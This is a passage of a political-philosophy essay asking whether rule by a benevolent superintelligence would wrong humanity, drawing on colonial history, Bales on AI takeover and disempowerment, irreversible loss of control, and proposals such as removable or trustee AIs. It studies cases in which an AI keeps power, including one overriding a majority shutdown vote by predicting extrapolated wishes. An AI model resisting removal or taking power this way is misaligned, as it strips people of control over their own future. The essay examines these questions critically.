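| Accountability: does it have to explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who had a six-month limit | Depends on technical progress |
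| Non-domination: can people contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience: can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

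In human institutions, one check can make up for a weakness in another. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still judge the results and replace its governor. Under a superintelligence, these checks would weaken together, because they all rely on overseers who can judge its performance for themselves.

The AI fails the subsidiarity test because its success would keep enlarging its role. A parliament that saw it handle treaties well might sensibly put it in charge of fisheries and then budgets, and each step would be democratic. Rost thinks independent review of its limits might slow this expansion. The AI also fails the resilience test because one AI is a single point of failure, though having several AIs check one another might reduce this risk.

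Rost thinks the other two failures need new theory, because better institutions can't repair them. On legitimacy, he distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS was opaque because its developer kept it secret, whereas a superintelligence might rule well because its thinking includes steps that no human mind can take. People could try to judge it by its results, but perhaps only the AI could tell whether their measures of success were any good. On non-domination, the usual remedy is to reform the institution, but the AI's power comes from the gap in ability between it and humans, which would remain after any reform.

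Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* had already extended Estlund's worry from human experts to ordinary algorithms, arguing that public decisions lose legitimacy when people can't understand the systems behind them. Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity is a problem only when it leads to violations of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have those duties in the relevant sense. If so, standards of legitimacy made for human rulers would apply less strongly to an AI. It would be odd, though, if owing people nothing protected a ruler from complaint. Defendants can still complain about a government that replaces their judge with a machine that owes them nothing.

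Rost considers the objection that tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to fail an AI, and replies that the same tests give varied results for human institutions. The legitimacy result is still less secure than it appears in the table. Rost concedes that legitimacy would become an engineering problem if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque. People can also often check an answer they couldn't have found, as a child can check a finished sudoku. The benevolent outside ruler is stipulated to give reasons that people can follow, so it avoids this failure. It still dominates people, but that may have little to do with whether its mind is comparable to theirs, since an army that nobody could defeat would dominate them just as thoroughly even if it were stupid.

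### What humanity would lose

Colonized peoples often had institutions to recover, but humanity has never had a government of its own. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity has no coherent goal, and that nuclear deterrence, though it has prevented catastrophe so far, isn't a case of humanity acting together. Renzo requires a self-determining community to be able to deliberate and act as a group, and humanity probably can't do that yet.

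The fact that humanity has never been a single self-governing country weakens the colonial argument less than it seems to, because many colonies hadn't been one either. The Philippine independence movement, for example, didn't have to show that Filipinos had once all governed themselves together. A ruler of the whole world would also end self-government in every country that has it. Norwegians could object that they no longer governed Norway, whether or not humanity is one people.

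People who live under a dictator have no self-government to lose. Others might lose theirs even without the outside ruler. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a few people with a near-monopoly on obedient AI could take control of everyone else. If the only alternative is rule by a few states or firms, a benevolent outside ruler takes little self-government from most people. But it still wrongs them by withholding it, just as a man who steals a bicycle from a thief wrongs the owner by refusing to return it, even if he looks after it better than the thief did.

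Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, helps to identify what people would lose. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. One person's power-to needn't reduce anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and also leave patients able to do more. It therefore doesn't follow from an AI's becoming very powerful that people become less so. They could still lose power in three ways:

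- Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach who trains a team with its consent has power over the players but doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation means that they can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

The benevolent outside ruler doesn't incapacitate anyone. Whether it dominates people depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales mentions a view, which republican theorists would reject, that power doesn't dominate people when it is used for their benefit. On that view, the ruler wouldn't dominate people. Either way, people have almost no influence over their civilisation's future, so disenfranchisement is the clearest loss.

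Disenfranchisement in this sense is a loss to the species, and individuals may not share it equally. If one man ruled the world, humanity would not be fully disenfranchised, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. If an AI then deposed him, humanity would become disenfranchised, but everyone except the dictator would have as little influence as before. How much a person loses depends on how much say she had and how much she could otherwise have gained.

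Bales also imagines a case in which people keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment. People might regret losing the rest of the galaxy, but the colonial argument gives little reason to call this a wrong, because nobody would be ruling them. Colonized peoples wanted to govern their own countries, and they could have done that without a say over uninhabited islands on the other side of the world.

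### Rule that might never end

Empires ended partly because they needed the people they ruled. British India depended on Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, and Gandhi asked Indians to stop cooperating. Bales argues that an AI would have most reason to control people when it could overpower them but still had something to gain from their labour or fear from their resistance. A much stronger AI might have little reason to oppress anyone. But people would also lose their means of putting pressure on it, such as strikes, because it would not need their labour.

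*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that holds that activating a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because people could never regain control or change its goals. Good goals wouldn't by themselves make the situation reversible. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if they kept their parliaments and elections, and they might get there by handing over one decision after another to systems that seemed more reliable. *On visions of a good future for humanity* similarly imagines a loss of control that starts out partial and voluntary and suddenly becomes permanent and coercive.

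Permanence strengthens the colonial argument because it removes the main liberal defence of empire, that foreign rule would prepare people to govern themselves. A superintelligence that kept power until people matched its abilities might never give it up. Permanence also enlarges the loss, because no later generation would have a part in government. In British India, by contrast, a woman might have lived and died without any part in governing her country, but her grandchildren did take part.

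### Which account transfers best

The account based on standing is the hardest to apply to rule by an AI. Much of the insult of colonial rule came from the false claim that the colonized were incapable, whereas a superintelligence might truthfully claim to be more capable than anyone alive. Kolodny also doubts that a person can rank below a machine. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* warns that blind deference to a superintelligence would undermine people's self-respect. That may be true, but the account applies most clearly to an AI that answers to its makers.

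The domination account applies to an AI almost unchanged. People under a master are unfree whether the master is local or foreign, clever or stupid, and whether or not they governed themselves before. But the account doesn't explain what further wrong an AI does by ruling, because a superintelligence would still dominate people after it gave up governing. A colonial power, by contrast, could lose much of its hold over a country by withdrawing.

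The argument from authorship transfers best, because a colonial governor and a ruling AI both make people's decisions for them. This is true even if the AI learned everything it knows from human writing and makes better laws than people would have made. Estlund's doubts about collective agents are a problem mainly for theories that give rights to the group itself. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, authorship belongs to individuals who share an intention, so humanity need not be an agent in its own right. But the account gives the strongest complaint to people who already decide things together, as Norwegians do. Humanity as a whole has decided very little together so far, so it would mostly be losing the chance to start.

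## Which forms of AI rule would answer the complaint

The benevolent outside ruler is an extreme case, because nobody authorised it, nobody can remove it, and it has the final say on everything. An equally capable and well-meaning AI could hold power on terms that give people a larger part in decisions. The table compares six such arrangements, assuming the AI keeps to the terms.

| Arrangement | Is it fair? | Do people decide their future? | People are authors only if |
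|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only carries out human decisions | Only if the people giving the orders are fair | Yes, if the public gives the orders | They understand the options, and the AI leaves the important choices to them |
| A fair vote authorises the AI, and another can remove it | Mostly, though some minorities may always lose | Largely | They can judge the AI, replace it and make it leave |
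| One vote authorises the AI for good | Among the voters, but not towards later generations | Once | They are among the original voters, and then only of the handover |
| The AI is a temporary trustee | Yes, though one generation bears the cost | Not until the trust ends | The AI doesn't control when it leaves, and they can still govern afterwards |
| The AI sets a few background rules | Yes, if the rules favour nobody | On whatever the rules leave open | The rules leave important choices open, and people can change them |
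| The AI acts on humanity's extrapolated will | Yes, if it weighs everyone equally | No | Their actual votes can overrule its predictions |

### An AI that carries out decisions

Suppose a parliament votes to end homelessness within ten years, and an AI works out how to do it. The voters seem to have chosen the result, much as a couple who hire a builder have chosen to extend their house, though their instruction leaves a great deal for the AI to decide. The AI could build flats on the edge of the city, buy up hotels, or pay people to take in their relatives, and each option would change the city in a different way.

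Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives an example that helps show which choices an AI may make by itself. A human assistant can decide how to format a document or where to buy lunch. If she orders new furniture without being asked, her employer can fairly feel wronged, even if he would have asked her to order it later. If he then tells her to make important decisions for him too, she no longer wrongs him by making them, but Slater thinks he may still feel that something is missing because he hasn't made them himself.

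An obedient AI could leave voters in the same position if their instructions became vague enough. To keep governing themselves, they would have to make the important choices and understand the alternatives. The AI would probably draft those alternatives, and it could influence the result by leaving some out. People would therefore need other sources of ideas, such as political parties or a rival AI.

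Rule by an obedient AI can still be unfair. If the AI perfectly carried out the decisions of one company's directors, everyone else would have complaints about both fairness and self-determination.

### An AI that voters can remove

Slater's main argument starts from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal for rule by lottery. Guerrero suggests replacing elected parliaments with many small legislatures, each dealing with one subject, such as agriculture. About 300 randomly chosen people would sit in each for three years. Buying influence over members would be a poor investment, since each would have a small say over one subject for a short time. Guerrero argues that these legislatures could make better laws than elected politicians do, and laws closer to what the public wants.

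Slater replies that if those two advantages settled how a country should make its laws, an AI that did even better on both should replace the lottery. Guerrero doesn't claim that they settle it. Slater calls this AI Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. Slater's Landru surveys the whole population, gives everyone's views equal weight, and can change a policy as soon as opinion changes. Politicians get used to adopting its proposals. When one of them eventually ignores its advice, with bad results, the angry public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all policy.

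Slater stipulates that Landru's laws are good and that well-informed citizens would have chosen them, but he thinks authorisation is still missing. He relies on Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, which requires people to decide for themselves what is valuable and to live by it, through decisions that make them responsible for how their lives go. Slater extends this to whole societies, arguing that citizens who merely receive the laws they would have wanted aren't responsible for them.

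One objection is that the referendum authorised Landru. Slater replies that one vote isn't enough, because autonomy depends on how people live over a long period. He also considers a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. Someone who gained the vote at 18 and died at 60 might never take part in one. Slater thinks people need more than an occasional say, though he doesn't specify how often they must vote.

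Slater also thinks that people can't authorise a decision they know nothing about, so the AI must be able to explain its reasons. Not everyone has to follow the explanation, as long as some people can follow it and explain it to others. He proposes letting a randomly chosen assembly or an AI draft laws, which the public would then vote on. Ireland did something similar when a citizens' assembly helped set the question for its referendum on abortion. People couldn't vote on every regulation a superintelligence might write, but Slater allows that in some cases it may be enough for them to choose the general direction.

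Regular votes on whether to keep the AI would make people authors of the fact that it governs, as Lovett and Zuehl say of a small society that could easily dismiss its elders. But the votes could change something only if people could judge the AI's work and someone else could take over. After forty years of excellent AI government, nobody might know how to run a tax office. A country could guard against this by putting humans in charge of a few ministries at a time, as pilots practise landing without the autopilot.

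The AI also has to leave when people tell it to. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A legal right to dismiss a superintelligence might therefore work only if it were willing to go. If it could be relied on to go, people could still be authors of their laws, though Sparrow would say they had a master.

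### One vote for all time

Suppose that after years of careful debate, 90% of the world's adults vote to give an AI the final say forever. The vote would be a real exercise of self-determination, but the voters would be joint authors only of the handover, not of the laws that followed. In Pettit's example, a drinker who gives a friend the key to her alcohol cabinet stays in control because she can get the key back at a day's notice. The voters would not have this kind of control, because they could never take back the final say.

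The great-grandchildren of people who voted for AI rule would be worse off than the voters, because they would never have had control themselves. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, point out that what humanity wants keeps changing as people are born, learn and die. A century after the vote, almost everyone living under the AI would have been born too late to vote. They could also complain that the arrangement is unfair, because it counts only one generation's votes.

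Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, and hardly anyone thinks this makes every old constitution illegitimate. But later generations can usually amend a constitution or, if necessary, overthrow the government that enforces it.

The best reason to make the AI permanent is that voters might dismiss it in anger, over a tax for example, a year before it would have stopped a plague. But a country could reduce that risk by requiring two votes, several years apart, to remove it.

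Yudkowsky rejects a design that would act on each individual's wishes separately, because humanity could move to it from a collective design but could never move back. The same reasoning favours a removable AI over a permanent one, because people could make a removable AI permanent later if they still wanted to, but could not reverse that choice.

### A trustee that has to leave

Yudkowsky didn't intend coherent extrapolated volition to be permanent. His *What I Think, If Not Why* similarly describes a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when people no longer needed it.

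The difficulty is who decides when people are ready to govern themselves. The powers that held League of Nations mandates also called themselves trustees, and the people they ruled couldn't end the trust. An AI might judge readiness more honestly, but people would still be waiting for its permission. A fixed end date would avoid this, though it might fall at a bad time, such as the year before an asteroid strike. To allow for that, the trust could end on the set date unless people voted to extend it for, say, five years.

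Whether people author anything during the trust depends on how it began. If they set it up themselves and chose its purpose, they could author what it achieved, much as a patient who agrees to an operation has chosen it even though she is unconscious while it happens. If the AI imposed itself, they could author nothing until it left, and those who died before then would never get the chance. A long trust is also somewhat unfair, because one generation gives up its self-government and later ones get most of the benefit.

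An AI ruler that leaves on time still doesn't answer the complaint if it has already made all the important decisions. Suppose it governs for sixty years and, on its last day, hands over a well-run world in which every piece of land and every asteroid has a permanent owner. People would get their parliaments back, but those parliaments would have much less to decide. People might also have lost the habit of governing. A good trustee would leave big questions open where it safely could, and would let people run more and more of their affairs before it left.

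### A few background rules

Yudkowsky suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition should choose universal background rules that work like laws of nature, and not try to perfect every detail of people's lives. One existing rule of this kind is that people age, weaken and die, which he would like to change. The new rules should be predictable, and few and simple enough for people to learn them all. He doesn't want programmers to build this plan in from the start, because he might be wrong about it and it could be hard to undo.

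An AI that imposed only a few rules would be fair if they favoured nobody, and people could make all their other laws themselves. But even a few rules could leave people with little to decide. A rule that made it impossible to build a deadly virus would leave politics mostly as it is. But if the AI stopped everyone from ageing, that would transform pensions, marriage and inheritance, and the AI would have decided a great deal for people even if they were delighted with the result.

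A harder problem is that the AI could foresee what people would do under each set of rules. *Free to Optimize* presents an argument about a similar case, in which an AI gives someone $250 and leaves. She works hard and ends up with $1,000,000. One side says her future depended on her, because she would have had only $250 if she had been lazy. The other says she wasn't steering her own future if the AI looked over the alternatives and chose the outcome before she had a chance to.

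Both sides seem partly right, and it may matter why the AI gave her the money. Suppose an AI compares a thousand sets of rules and picks the one under which Norwegians will vote for high taxes in 2090, because it wants high taxes there. The AI will have chosen the result even though the Norwegians cast the votes. If it picks the rules because they prevent murder, and merely foresees the taxes, the decision to have high taxes looks much more like the Norwegians' own. An AI that couldn't avoid foreseeing everything could choose by lottery among sets of rules that prevented murder equally well.

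People also need some way to change the rules, or the arrangement becomes a milder version of rule by the departed lawgiver. Anthropic's constitution for its AI, Claude, raises the same issue on a small scale. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), it requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. It makes sense to list these separately, because a benevolent outside ruler would disempower people without killing anyone. But thezvi notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document is expected to need changes and doesn't specify who must approve them.

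### Predicting what people want

Suppose an election official can predict perfectly how everyone would vote. The night before the election he fills in all the ballots himself, counts them and cancels the vote. The result is exactly what it would have been. It may even be fairer than a real election, because it includes ballots for people who would have been too ill to reach a polling station.

Most people would be furious that the official decided without a vote, even though nobody can complain that he gave their opinion too little weight. Fairness depends on how much each person's views count, and an accurate prediction of those views can be weighed just as well as a ballot. The self-determination complaint is about who makes the decision, and the official made it without the voters. One could object that he can't know how the last day of campaigning would have changed people's minds, but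 that is a doubt about his accuracy, and a better predictor could allow for the campaign too.

An AI that follows humanity's extrapolated will is in the official's position, except that it also corrects people's mistakes. It can therefore weigh everyone equally without giving anyone a part in the decision.

Konya and colleagues start from self-determination, the principle that humanity should be able to choose its own future. They conclude that if all powerful systems, or a single all-powerful one, are to aim at one future, humanity itself must choose that aim, which they call a universal alignment target. They propose the will of humanity as the target and picture it as a table. Each row is a person, each column is a statement about the future, such as one about global temperature, and each cell records how well the statement fits what that person wants.

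They argue that aiming at this target amounts to letting humanity choose. That conclusion seems hasty, because the official also aimed at what the voters would have chosen. Their method of filling in the table is more promising. They hold that a person's will shows only in voluntary actions, and that measuring it requires people to act while understanding what difference their action will make. One of their examples is voting in an election. People who take part in this way are deciding something.

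But people could fill in very little of the table. Konya and colleagues suppose that everyone on Earth contributes one statement, and that judging a statement takes ten seconds. If everyone did nothing else for a year, they would complete 0.04% of the table, so an AI would have to predict nearly all of it. People could still set the broad aims themselves if they voted on those, left the AI to predict the details, and kept the power to overrule it. They would also need to settle how to combine conflicting wishes, which Konya and colleagues leave open.

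Under Yudkowsky's proposal, if humanity's extrapolated volition were that the system should not run, it would replace itself with something people wanted or shut down in an orderly way. This is a good safeguard against an AI that does things people would come to hate, but it offers less to people who want to make the final decision themselves. Suppose 70% of people vote to shut the system down, but it predicts that 80% would want to keep it if they knew more. The vote would count for something in the calculation, but the system might well stay on.

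Before the launch, actual people would have a veto. Yudkowsky says the programmers may stop the project, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but may not adjust the outcome to suit themselves. This limits the programmers' power, though one judge's answer would still outweigh everybody else's. The veto is also temporary, because he thinks the programmers must eventually set the AI irrevocably in motion.

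If everyone shared a permanent off switch, such as a referendum every few years, the AI would still use extrapolation to decide what to do, but people could remove it. Yudkowsky might have some sympathy with this. He writes that the system would have no moral authority over him, and that he needs to make his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote".

### The complaint in politics

Campaigners and politicians now make the self-determination complaint too, usually alongside worries about safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed it could be done "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

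The public buy-in condition reflects the self-determination complaint. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, its builders would still need public support. But people might support building a superintelligence, as they might support a new airport, and have no say in what it did afterwards. The word "controllably" helps, since the public could remove an AI that it controlled. The statement doesn't specify whose support would count, so people in small countries could still make the fairness complaint.

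*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes two supporters who make the complaint more directly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, says that AI developers haven't asked humanity whether this is OK, and that the institute did. But the institute's poll surveyed only Americans, 64% of whom said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This result is better evidence that people distrust the technology than that they would object to a ruler they knew to be good.

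On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he wants:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
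- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Much of the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is about preventing harm. Burnham reads out a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. A benevolent outside ruler would easily be a force for good, but it would not meet the requirement that people can step in, or Burnham's demand that elected governments shape the future of AI. Both the requirement and the demand express the self-determination complaint.

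Human control can be very unfair, depending on which humans have it. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A human would then be in control, but most of humanity can't vote for the American president. Control by elected governments, which Burnham refers to, is an improvement because it gives many more people a part in the decision.

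The word "always" would rule out permanently handing power to an AI, even if a large majority voted for it. That restricts what people may choose now but protects the choices of people not yet born. A trustee or a set of background rules would be acceptable only if people could intervene, and an AI that followed their extrapolated will would have to give way when they actually objected.

Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. Norway isn't a member of the G20, so a Norwegian might agree with every guardrail in the compact and still object that her government had no vote on them.
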